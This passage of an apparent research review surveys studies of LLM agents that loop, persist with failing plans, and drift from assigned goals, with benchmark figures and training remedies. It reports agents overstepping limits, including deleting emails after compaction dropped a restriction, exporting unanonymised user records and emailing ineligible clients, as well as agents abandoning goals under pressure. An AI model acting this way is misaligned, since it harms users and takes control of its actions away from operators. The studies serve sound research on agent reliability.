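Many agents that miss a change in their circumstances carry on with the old plan. Agents also carry on when nothing has changed and the plan isn't working. This may be perseveration, as when the invoice agent keeps running the same install command with no network connection. It may instead be escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. For example, an agent that has spent forty steps on one patch may keep going because giving up would waste them.

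Continuing with a plan after a lot of work can be the right choice, but past work should count only if it changes the plan's chance of success or the number of steps remaining. Suppose an agent has spent 40 steps on a patch, and a correct fix is worth 100 steps of work. The patch has a 30% chance of success and needs 10 more steps, so continuing is worth $30 - 10 = 20$. Another approach has a 60% chance and needs 20 steps, so switching is worth $60 - 20 = 40$. The agent should switch, and the 40 steps already spent are not part of either calculation. If those steps had left the patch nearly finished, with an 80% chance of success, continuing would be worth $80 - 10 = 70$ and the agent should continue.

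### What counts as a loop

Researchers usually detect perseveration by looking for loops, but their definitions differ so much that the rates can't be compared directly.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result. In one run, an agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. Repeated checks on an unfinished download would also count as a loop if they returned the same result, even if waiting were sensible.

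On CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into interactive tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B looped at least once in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did so in 21.3%.

*TIDE* (2026) measures the share of an agent's actions that belong to loops. It treats a run as a path through states, such as positions in a game or pages of a website. A cycle is a stretch of the path that leaves a state and returns to it, and a loop is a cycle that exactly repeats the one just before it. The loop ratio is

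$$LR = \frac{\sum_{l_{ij} \in \mathcal{L}_{loop}} (j-i)}{\text{total actions}}$$

where $l_{ij}$ is a loop running from step $i$ to step $j$. An agent that clicks a dead button four times and does nothing else has a loop ratio of 75%, since only the first click was new.

In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, loops made up 63.3% of Mistral-7B's actions and 32.0% of Qwen3-4B's. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was at most 0.2% in each of five text environments. But size helped less for agents that operate a screen. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large model, spent 32.6% of its actions in Android apps on loops. Some of these agents may have had the right plan but missed the button, since clicks made up about half of the looping actions for most agents on desktop tasks. LoLoop measurements are also less exact for screens, because a program compares screenshots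 to decide whether the state is the same and may miss small changes.

In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) had models travel from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, with a limit of 30 steps. They count a loop whenever a model visits any page twice, which is a loose definition because going back can be a sensible way out of a dead end. When the shortest route was three or four links (easy games), Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of games and still won 62% of the games where it looped. When the shortest route was seven or eight links (hard games), it looped in 86% and won only 10% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of the hard games and won about 12% of those.

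In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent that is already repeating itself will stop. They froze runs at points where the history contained repeated actions, then asked various models from 2024 and early 2025 for the next action. A judge model assessed whether each reply recognised the problem and tried something else. Among models with complete results, the rate of clear failure ranged from 22.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 59.1% (Llama 3.1 70B). Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed more often than its predecessor, in 32.5% of cases. The judge agreed with people on only about three quarters of a sample from the whole benchmark, so small differences between models mean little. The test also doesn't measure how often agents get into loops.

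### Do loops cause failure?

Runs with loops fail more often. When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from summaries of its history, it failed in 48% of CodeGym runs with a loop and 12% of those without. But a difficult task can cause both the loop and the failure.

The way runs end also exaggerates the connection between looping and losing. A model stops playing the Wikipedia game when it wins, so a losing game runs for all 30 steps and gives the model many more chances to revisit a page. Gemini 3 Pro won every hard game in which it didn't loop, but this is less surprising given that a 30-step game would rarely go without a repeated page.

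Chen and colleagues' data give another reason for caution. When Qwen3-8B had its full history, the odds of failure were 1.6 times as high in runs with a loop as in runs without one, and 2.0 times as high in runs where a repeated call returned new information. Both kinds of repetition may mainly be signs that the agent is having trouble.

Removing the loops is a better test of whether they matter. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid them, which cut the average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7 but raised success only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For this model, most of the repeated work wasted time but didn't cause the failures. Similar training raised success by about seven percentage points for the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3, so loops probably kept the larger models from completing some tasks. The training may have changed other behaviour too.

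### Why agents repeat themselves

The explanation with the best evidence is that the agent has lost the record of what it did. Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 points in CodeGym runs and sampled Qwen3-8B's next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Only the record differed, so its absence caused the extra repeats.

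Agents lose such records in ordinary use when the scaffold summarises a long conversation. Summarising the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens raised the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop from 29.0% to 57.3%. With a limit of 1,400 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 33.1% to 61.9% on the tasks long enough to need a summary. Current models can handle far more tokens than this, so the rates may not apply to most products, but summarising could still cause loops in any run that outgrows the model's context window.

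Lost history can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs with or without summaries. Qwen3-8B, working from summaries, repeated a call that was still in its context word for word in 25.2% of runs. Keeping a list of past actions in the summary did not help either, with loops in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs, depending on the type of list. In another of the researchers' tests, though, a one-line note about a single past action worked about as well as the original record. Perhaps a note has less effect when it is one of dozens.

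Repetition in the context might also encourage more repetition, because language models learn to continue text, and repetitive text often keeps repeating. *MIRAGE-Bench* offers some support for this. Its frozen histories came from runs by several models, so a model could continue a loop that it had neither started nor invested in.

However, Chen and colleagues found that seeing a past action normally makes a model less likely to repeat it, though this effect weakened over time. At points where Qwen3-8B had looped, it repeated the action in 16.5% of samples when the action's record was in context, but in only 4.9% when the history ended just after the action's first use. A single record may therefore discourage the model from repeating an action, while many repetitions establish a pattern that outweighs this effect. This is a guess, because the researchers did not vary the number of repetitions.

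Agents may also persist because failed actions give them nothing new to respond to. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, studied this with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle in which some parts block others. Trying to move a blocked part changes nothing, so the model's next observation is the same as its last. In a simulated version, they randomly gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, false reports about the results of its actions. They counted a loop if any sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial.

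With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials and looped in about 80%. When 40% of the reports were false, its success rate rose 2.85-fold, to about 66%, and loops were about 26% less common. False reports can't have helped the model understand the puzzle, so they may have helped by disrupting the repetition. But some of the fall in loops may be a result of success, because a solved trial ends early and has less time for loops. Each rate of false reports also had only 30 trials.

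A model's past mistakes can make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025), models kept a running total over many turns and were given both the plan and the facts they needed. The researchers then edited the history to contain more or fewer wrong answers, and the models made more mistakes when it contained more. Using larger models did not solve the problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

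That experiment concerns accuracy, but it suggests how a failing run could get worse even if the task gets no harder. Reasoning protects less reliably against loops. In *TIDE*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B looped less than the ordinary version in FrozenLake (9.8% of actions compared with 32.0%), but more in a game about stacking blocks (28.5% compared with 15.8%).

*TIDE* attributes loops partly to overconfidence, because models had lower action entropy during loops than at other times. Entropy is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one action. A model copying a pattern from its context would also have low entropy, so the finding doesn't distinguish overconfidence from the other explanations.

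Finally, an agent may detect that it is repeating itself but fail to find an alternative. Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games played by Gemini 3 Pro and 18 by Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly all the games with loops, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had returned to an earlier page. In many of these games, it still went back and forth until it ran out of steps.

In one game, Gemini had to reach the page for Rojhuwas, an Indian village in the Bawal area of Rewari district. It spent most of the game going back and forth between the Bawal and Rewari pages. Each choice was reasonable, because either page might well have linked to the village. The prompt listed the pages Gemini had visited but not its earlier reasoning, so on each return it faced nearly the same question and tended to give the same answer. In another game, Gemini twice followed the link from the Parthenon to Athens for almost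 the same reasons. On a later visit it noticed the loop, chose Ephesus instead, and won.

Qwen3-8B also seems to have had trouble getting out of loops. At 250 points where it had looped, Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the repeated action and to the action that eventually broke the loop. It gave the loop-breaking action the higher probability only 49.6% of the time.

### Persisting because of past investment

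None of these mechanisms requires the agent to take into account what it has already spent. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports 6,500 trials that tested directly whether o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, does this. The trials were based on a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, in which people tended to put more money into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves.

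In the first study, o4-mini played a finance executive allocating research money between two divisions of a company. One division received $10 million. The model then learned how that division had performed over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. In half of the trials the model had made the first investment itself, and in the others a predecessor had. The table shows how much of the $20 million the model gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

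| Who made the first investment | After failure | After success |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model cut funding to the failing division, and cut it slightly more when it had made the original choice itself. This is the reverse of Staw's result. In the 500 trials where the model's own choice had failed, it never gave that division more than $8 million. In a second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a failing division, and never supported the plan.

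These results may overstate how well o4-mini would do in an unfamiliar situation. The prompts followed the original experiment closely, and the model could have learned from its training data what the experiment tested and which answer was considered rational.

Escalation was common in the other two studies. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials. When one made the decision and the other only advised, they escalated in 46.2%. Equals may escalate more because they tend to agree with whatever either of them proposes first. If so, the problem would come more from group discussion than from attachment to past spending.

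In the last study, o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed a declining division for over twenty years and now had $50 million to divide. The vice-president was going through a divorce, had a child's tuition to pay, might lose their job, and held stock options tied to the division. On average, o4-mini gave the division 68.95% of the money.

This shows that a prompt can produce behaviour that looks like escalation, but the behaviour has several possible explanations. The stock options gave the character a selfish reason to support the division, regardless of past spending. The model may also have been predicting what such a person would do, and a convincing portrayal would probably include some bad judgement. The prompt introduced all the pressures together, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered.

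### Would an agent escalate in its own work?

The first study is the most relevant to agents, because the model made the initial investment itself in half of the trials. But it made only one choice, and the money was imaginary. A coding agent that has spent forty steps on a patch has a long record of its own work in context, including its arguments for the approach. That record could make the agent persist where one earlier decision would not. The role-played study is less relevant, since coding agents are rarely given personal stakes such as a marriage or savings.

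Persistence in real agent tasks is hard to attribute to past investment. In Liu and colleagues' study, programming agents wrote incorrect reproduction tests and kept patching the code to satisfy them. The agents may have kept the tests because of the work already put into them, or they may have failed to detect that the tests were wrong. The loop studies use interactive tasks but don't vary how much an agent has invested. Barkett and colleagues do vary responsibility for an investment, but not in agent tasks.

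A better test could combine the two approaches. An experimenter would freeze a coding agent at a point where its patch is failing and a more promising approach is available. The history would show either five or forty steps of work on the patch, with the same code and the same chances of success. The experimenter would pad the shorter history with unrelated work, because a long context could itself affect the choice. Another version would attribute the forty steps to a colleague. If the agent stuck with the patch more often after forty steps of its own work than after five steps or a colleague's forty, that would be good evidence of escalation. If it stuck with the patch equally often in every version, the cause would probably be something other than escalation.

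### What breaks a loop

Chen and colleagues compared several remedies on the same 300 CodeGym tasks. The agent was Qwen3-8B, and its history was summarised except where noted in the table.

| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Full history instead of summaries | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Memory that retrieves past steps | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 |
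| List of tried actions in the summary | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.5 |
| Blocking repeated calls | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Reflection when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| DeLoop training | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| DeLoop with examples from other tasks | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

Differences of two or three points in the share of tasks solved could be chance.

A loop detector is easy to build. The coding agent OpenHands, for instance, treats an agent as stuck when the same action gives the same result four times in a row. Chen and colleagues' blocker also refused every repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. The 46.7% figure includes these refused calls; counting only calls that actually ran, loops fell to 5.7% of runs. But the agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker, and it solved no more tasks. A detector can limit the damage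 from repetition or alert a person, but it may not help the agent find a better action.

Asking the agent to reflect when it got stuck made almost no difference. This is consistent with the Wikipedia games, where models often recognised a loop but stayed in it.

Starting with a fresh context helps only if the agent doesn't need the information it loses. *TIDE* scored agents by the average share of tasks they had solved over a run. In FrozenLake, where the whole grid is visible, removing the history raised Phi-4-reasoning's score from 48.8 to 70.7. But in household tasks, where agents have to remember what they found in other rooms, removing it reduced most models' scores to nearly zero. Cutting off old messages without summarising them also raised the share of Qwen3-8B's CodeGym runs with loops to 65.3%. An agent starting afresh therefore needs a reliable record of what has been done and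 what failed. Chowdhury's experiment with GPT-5 is consistent with this, as the model did much better when a summary of finished and remaining work replaced its old messages.

Training had by far the largest effect on loops. DeLoop takes its examples from the agent's own runs. When the agent repeats itself and later does something different, the repeated action becomes the bad example, $y^-$, and the first later action that breaks the loop becomes the good one, $y^+$. In the server task, the bad example was searching again and the good one was marking the server as visited. Both are paired with $x$, the context just before the repeat, and training reduces the loss

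$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in preference. The loss falls as the model in training favours the good action over the bad one more than the original model did. Nobody has to label the examples or know whether the run succeeded.

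Both actions in each pair matter. Training the model only to imitate the good actions left loops in 37.7% of runs. In a separate test, the untrained model looped in 66.1% of runs, and a model trained on pairs of randomly chosen actions looped in 54.8% after brief training and 69.5% after longer training. The full method also reduced loops on unfamiliar tasks, but by different amounts. With examples from other tasks added, it cut loops on a set of web research questions from 22.4% of runs to 1.2% without changing accuracy. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, it cut them only from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the agent still solved almost no tasks.

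Part of the improvement comes from giving up early. Chen and colleagues returned both models to 250 points where the original had looped. The trained model repeated itself in 6.0% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the original. It was no more likely to choose the action that had eventually broken the loop, but it submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. Shorter runs don't explain all of the reduction in loops, since the trained model also looped less at the same stage of a run. Between the sixth and tenth steps, for example, loops made up 4.1% of its actions, compared with 22.3% for the original.

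The training also made the model somewhat less likely to retry when retrying was reasonable, as it is when an agent is waiting for a server to restart. When an earlier call had returned a different result, so that trying again made sense, the original model retried in 51.7% of samples and the trained model in 36.1%. The trained model still retried far more often in these cases than in true loops, where it repeated the call in only 8.3% of samples.

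Even less is known about how to prevent escalation. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on short scenarios about several biases of judgement, including sunk costs. Accuracy was 4.4 points lower when the prompt warned that mental shortcuts can mislead than when it encouraged the shortcuts. This figure covers all the biases together, so it doesn't show that a warning would make escalation worse. Barkett and colleagues' results suggest that giving the decision to a single model with no personal stake in the project might help, but they did not test this as a remedy.

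## Do agents drift from their goal over long tasks?

Goal drift is the movement of an agent's behaviour away from its assigned goal over the course of a task. It can happen even when the agent gives up failing plans at the right time. As the invoice agent's case showed, drifting from a goal is different from departing from a plan. If an agent managing a low-emission investment fund follows the same routine every quarter but gradually comes to choose the most profitable stocks whatever their emissions, it has drifted while keeping to its plan. Skipping a quarter's purchases to sell shares in a company that has just opened a coal mine would depart from the plan but still serve the goal.

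Drift is often hard to identify in real cases. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that evaluators still lack a criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives. Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by setting tasks in which two goals call for opposite actions, so each choice shows which goal the agent is pursuing.

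### Measuring drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made the first controlled measurement, in *Technical Report*. Their agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context, gives it the goal of either minimising emissions or maximising profits. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives new prices and uses tools to buy and sell. The stocks fall into two groups, one suited to each goal, so money spent on one goal is not available for the other. There are four settings:

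- *Baseline.* The agent starts with no holdings and nobody pushes it towards the other goal.
- *Pressure.* The agent receives emails from unhappy stakeholders, news of rivals doing well with the other strategy, and distracting technical questions. Once it begins to drift, it also sees news that praises the fund. None of the messages tells it to change its goal.
- *Goal switching.* The prompt tells the agent to pursue the other goal first, as a step towards the real one. For example, it might seek profits until the fund reaches a certain size and then minimise emissions. It has to notice for itself when the fund has reached that size.
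- *Both.* The agent switches goals, and the messages then push it back towards the temporary one.

The score for drift through action compares a run with its baseline:

$$GD_{actions} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of available money that the agent invests in stocks suited to its goal, with $\phi_b$ for the baseline run and $\phi_e$ for the run under test. If the agent invests 80% of its money in suitable stocks at baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$.

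Drift through inaction applies only after goal switching, when the agent still owns stocks it bought for the temporary goal:

$$GD_{inaction} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

This time $\psi$ is the share of the final portfolio still in the unsuitable stocks, minus the share at baseline. An agent that ends with 35% of its portfolio in high-emission companies, against 5% at baseline, scores 0.3. It might have invested all its new money correctly but never sold the unsuitable stocks it already held. Arike and colleagues told the agents to sell these stocks, so keeping them was a failure to follow instructions.

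Both scores set negative differences to zero before averaging over runs, so random variation adds a little apparent drift even if the pressure has no effect. This matters for scores close to zero but not for the large ones.

### What the 2024 models did

All four 2024 models drifted under pressure when the prompt only stated the goal. Their drift scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to minimise emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to maximise profits. The stronger models drifted more in the profit version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

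A firmer prompt nearly eliminated this drift. It described profit as the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely, or swapped the two. The size of the effect suggests that much of the earlier drift came from how the agents interpreted their instructions. A fund manager told only to maximise profits might reasonably give some weight to objections from the fund's own stakeholders.

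The firmer prompt did not fully prevent drift after goal switching. Drift increased with the time an agent had spent on the temporary goal, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted. It never invested new money wrongly in 240 runs, and it sold slightly less than it should have only in the hardest conditions, where the temporary phase could last 64 quarters and fill over 90,000 tokens. Across the models, agents drifted more through inaction than through action.

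Agents can handle some temporary goals. In a grid world from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached its target in every run, although a useless key still influenced its behaviour when there was no door. The key stops mattering as soon as the door is open, whereas the trading agent has to pursue its temporary goal for much longer and nothing in its environment forces it to stop.

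Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift after goal switching. They first replaced the whole temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. If agents drifted because the system prompt was far back in the context, they should have drifted here too. Drift was much lower for every model, except for Haiku's drift through inaction.

Next they tested whether agents were imitating their own past behaviour. They replaced the agent's earlier messages and tool calls with random strings but kept the user's messages. The longer this history was, the more the agents drifted, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most here. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. The drift score is also hard to interpret in this test, because an agent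 that copies random strings makes no trades and so receives the maximum score without having adopted another goal.

In a final experiment, models continued histories written by other models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet invested new money wrongly for the first time when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual differences were again too small to be significant, but the idea led to a much larger experiment.

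### Drift inherited from another model

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with models from 2025. They measured drift from the current portfolio:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{system} - B_{misaligned}}{B_{total}}\right)$$

$B_{system}$ is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, $B_{misaligned}$ is the money in the other group, and $B_{total}$ is the whole budget. The score is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks, 1 if it is all in the wrong ones, and 0.2 if 80% is in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones. An agent that corrects its mistakes can return to 0, which was impossible under the earlier cumulative score. An agent that holds only cash scores 0.5, so a score near the middle does not necessarily mean that the agent is pursuing the other goal.

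The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure when given a firm prompt and the goal of maximising profits. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten quarters, still under pressure. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved even further from the goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but did not get all the way back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it fully. Results varied a good deal between runs. They might also have been different if the models had continued a different run.

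The newer models inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, as well as a misleading text and all the messages that had encouraged GPT-4o mini to buy those stocks. An agent that does little after taking over would score badly because of the portfolio alone. The portfolio can't explain the scores of Qwen3-235B and Gemini, whose own actions made matters worse, but it could explain some of the milder cases. Pairing the drifted history with a clean portfolio, and a clean history with the drifted portfolio, would show how much each contributes.

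The pattern was similar when agents pursued low emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then had to return to pursuing profits. When the newer models had done the first phase themselves, they consistently recognised the switch and most drifted little afterwards, although Qwen3-235B and both versions of Sonnet 4.5 did worse. When models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had done the 32-quarter phase and ten further quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. The others mostly named the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held.

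This failure differs from the one in the 2024 models. When Arike and colleagues asked those agents to state their goal at the end of the hardest setting, the models that drifted most also named the wrong goal most often. Asking the agents for their goal could therefore have caught much of that drift, but it would miss an agent that describes its goal correctly and leaves the old holdings unchanged.

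Menon and colleagues count the unsold stocks as drift because their prompt required the agent to use its whole budget, including current holdings. When they removed this requirement in the first takeover test, GPT-5 mini no longer returned fully to the goal, while the other models' behavior changed little, if at all. This suggests that some of GPT-5 mini's apparent drift came from uncertainty about what the instruction covered.

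### Reversed goals, conflicting orders and hospital queues

An agent that imitates its history should struggle most when that history conflicts with its current goal. Menon and colleagues had each model maximise profits for 15 quarters, then edited the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change in a message. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits, but the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. The agents that kept seeking profits may not have noticed the edit, or may have trusted 15 quarters of consistent behaviour over the one line that contradicted it.

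*mini-psych-agent* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much simpler game. GPT and DeepSeek agents with most types of memory repeated a rewarded choice 81% to 99% of the time even when the experimenters had reversed the goal, compared with 25% for human participants.

Resistance to drift might also come from a general habit of prioritizing the system prompt over everything else. To test this, Menon and colleagues added a user message telling the agent to pursue the opposite goal, with no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. But Qwen3-235B, which had drifted in several other tests, came next, and the Gemini models, which had handled the reversed goal well, usually obeyed the user. This test also doesn't closely resemble drift, since the agent is responding to an explicit new instruction.

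The last test was set in a hospital emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critical patients could die while waiting, and administrators sent messages urging the agent to put the most serious cases first. The test measured drift as the share of possible wrong orderings that appeared in the queue. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned rule. After taking over a drifted queue from GPT-4o mini under pressure, all but Qwen3-235B recovered well.

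Menon and colleagues think agents recovered better on the queue task mainly because sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. The agent can correct the whole queue in one step, whereas a trader has to work out what to sell and what to buy. Each hospital test had only five runs per model, so small differences between models mean little.

### Rules that conflict with a model's values

Most people would expect a model to have a preference between treating the sickest patients and treating the insured ones. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) examined how such preferences affect drift in programming work. They used the open-source coding agent OpenCode with three models from 2025: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

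The agent worked in three codebases. In one, a function exports users' records and has a setting to anonymise them. In half of the experiments, the agent had a standing rule to export raw records, to keep the data useful, and in the other half it had a rule to anonymise them. The other two codebases set convenience against security (whether to write passwords into the code) and efficiency against security (whether to check a user's credentials again before each sensitive operation). The agent did 12 programming tasks in random order. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule, ranging from a colleague's suggestion to a warning about regulators. Each condition had ten runs, and a program checked whether each new piece of code followed the rule.

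GPT-5 mini never broke the raw-data rule when there were no comments, but broke it almost every time when comments argued for privacy. When comments argued for security over efficiency, its violation rate reached 100% by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy, and towards security over convenience, but rarely broke the efficiency rule. Neither model often broke rules that favoured privacy or security when comments argued against those rules.

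Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift more readily towards values they already hold. The comparison supports this for GPT-5 mini and Haiku, but the comments pushing agents in the two directions may not have been equally persuasive. A legal department notice to stop raw exports immediately looks like a newer company policy, whereas a fellow developer's tip about saving 150 milliseconds does not. An agent might follow the notice because it believes the original rule is out of date, regardless of its own values. Most of the rules favouring convenience were also strange, since few companies would insist on passwords in source code.

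Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception. It drifted away from protecting privacy and told the user it was exporting full records without anonymisation so they would be useful for training models. The researchers suspect that Grok's own training gave less weight to safety.

The rise in violations over a run is also hard to interpret because comments build up in the context as the agent works, so the length of the run and the amount of persuasion increase together. Without comments, violations rose over time only under the password rule, for GPT-5 mini and Grok. A second model that read the changes found no sign that those violations were deliberate.

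None of the messages in the trading simulation made GPT-5 mini drift from its goal, but comments in code did. A model's resistance to drift in one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to its resistance in another.

### Why agents drift

Four explanations each fit some of these results. They differ in what should increase drift and in what should reduce it.

| Explanation | Drift should increase with | Drift should fall if someone |
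|---|---|---|
| The goal fades or vanishes from the context | Distance from the goal, or a summary that omits it | Restates the goal |
| The agent imitates its history | A record of actions towards another goal | Removes or replaces that record |
| The instructions are unclear | Vague or incomplete prompts | Spells out what the goal covers |
| The model prefers another goal | A goal that opposes its trained values | Assigns the goal it prefers |

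Under the first explanation, an instruction can either lose influence while it is still in the context or drop out of the context. The filler experiment by Arike and colleagues is evidence that distance from the instruction is not important for a main goal. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) also reports no clear link between breakdowns in a long simulated vending business and a full context window.

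Models do seem to follow smaller instructions less reliably as a task goes on. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models formatting rules and then had them investigate a software fault. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It always included a required incident number. Perhaps this is because every earlier reply contains the number as an example to copy, while obeying a ban leaves no visible example. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all its rules throughout, so the decline isn't inevitable.

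An agent that fails to follow an instruction once may still follow it later. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that the odds of an agent following an instruction fell by about 5.6% on average with each additional function it wrote, though not steadily. After their first failure, agents still complied 55% of the time.

The evidence for drift is much stronger when the instructions disappear from the agent's context. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Later, a user asked for something that broke the rule. No model complied while the rule was in its context, but after the scaffold compacted the conversation, the models complied in 30% of runs. Chen then edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rules in 60% of runs when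 the summary left them out and in none when Chen put them back.

The choice of model to write the summary mattered more than the choice of model to act on it. In a test of company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summary and in 53% when it used one written by DeepSeek. An agent can therefore also inherit drift from a different model through what that model's summary leaves out.

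These rules limit how an agent may pursue its goal, and they may get lost because summaries are written to keep the task going. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user told it only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the restriction. In one summary, the task had become deleting promotional and spam emails.

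Restating the restriction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In those sessions the agent deleted emails even though it had just read the restriction, so a missing instruction can't explain all of the effect. The summary still described the job as deleting emails, and that description seems to have influenced the agent too.

Imitation best explains the takeover results, because the system prompt stated the right goal throughout. It also explains why switching goals is much harder than resisting pressure. An agent can resist pressure by repeating what it has already done, but switching requires it to do something its history contains no example of. Imitation may also be part of the cause of repetition loops. Imitation alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 was unaffected, or why the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 adopted a reversed goal and the ordinary version didn't. Models evidently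 differ in how far they check their history against their instructions.

Much of what researchers have measured as drift comes from unclear instructions. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026), an agent sent client updates for a simulated Hong Kong asset management firm. Over six messages, a manager asked for more recipients, ending with a request for "a serious number by end of day". When the prompt stated the three conditions for receiving the email, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt said only that the agent helps with client communications, it contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, and in one run it emailed 220 people although only 14 were eligible.

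It is debatable whether the agent with the vague prompt drifted from its goal, because nobody had told it the limits. The agent that knew the limits provides better evidence of drift. In all 15 runs, it searched at least once for people outside the permitted group, and in most it then decided not to email them. Counting only the emails would have missed the runs in which it came close to contacting these people but did not.

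The model's preferences seem to affect the direction of drift more than whether drift occurs. GPT-5 mini accepted the raw-data rule until it encountered an argument against it. Arike and colleagues also found that messages worked best when they appealed to values such as helpfulness, for example by saying that higher profits would help pension funds. In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 points for rules such as protecting secrets, which models tend to follow without being told.

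Voroshilov's results suggest the same, though Voroshilov interprets them differently. With one set of client records, the search found 14 people. Dropping the marketing-consent requirement would have raised that to 140, and dropping the investor-status requirement would have raised it to 94. The agent dropped investor status and kept consent. It dropped consent only with other records, where relaxing investor status would have yielded just 19 people. Voroshilov concludes that the agent gave up whichever rule was easiest to give up, regardless of legal importance. But in the first case, dropping consent would have added more people, which suggests that the agent gave consent some extra weight.

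### Does drift keep growing?

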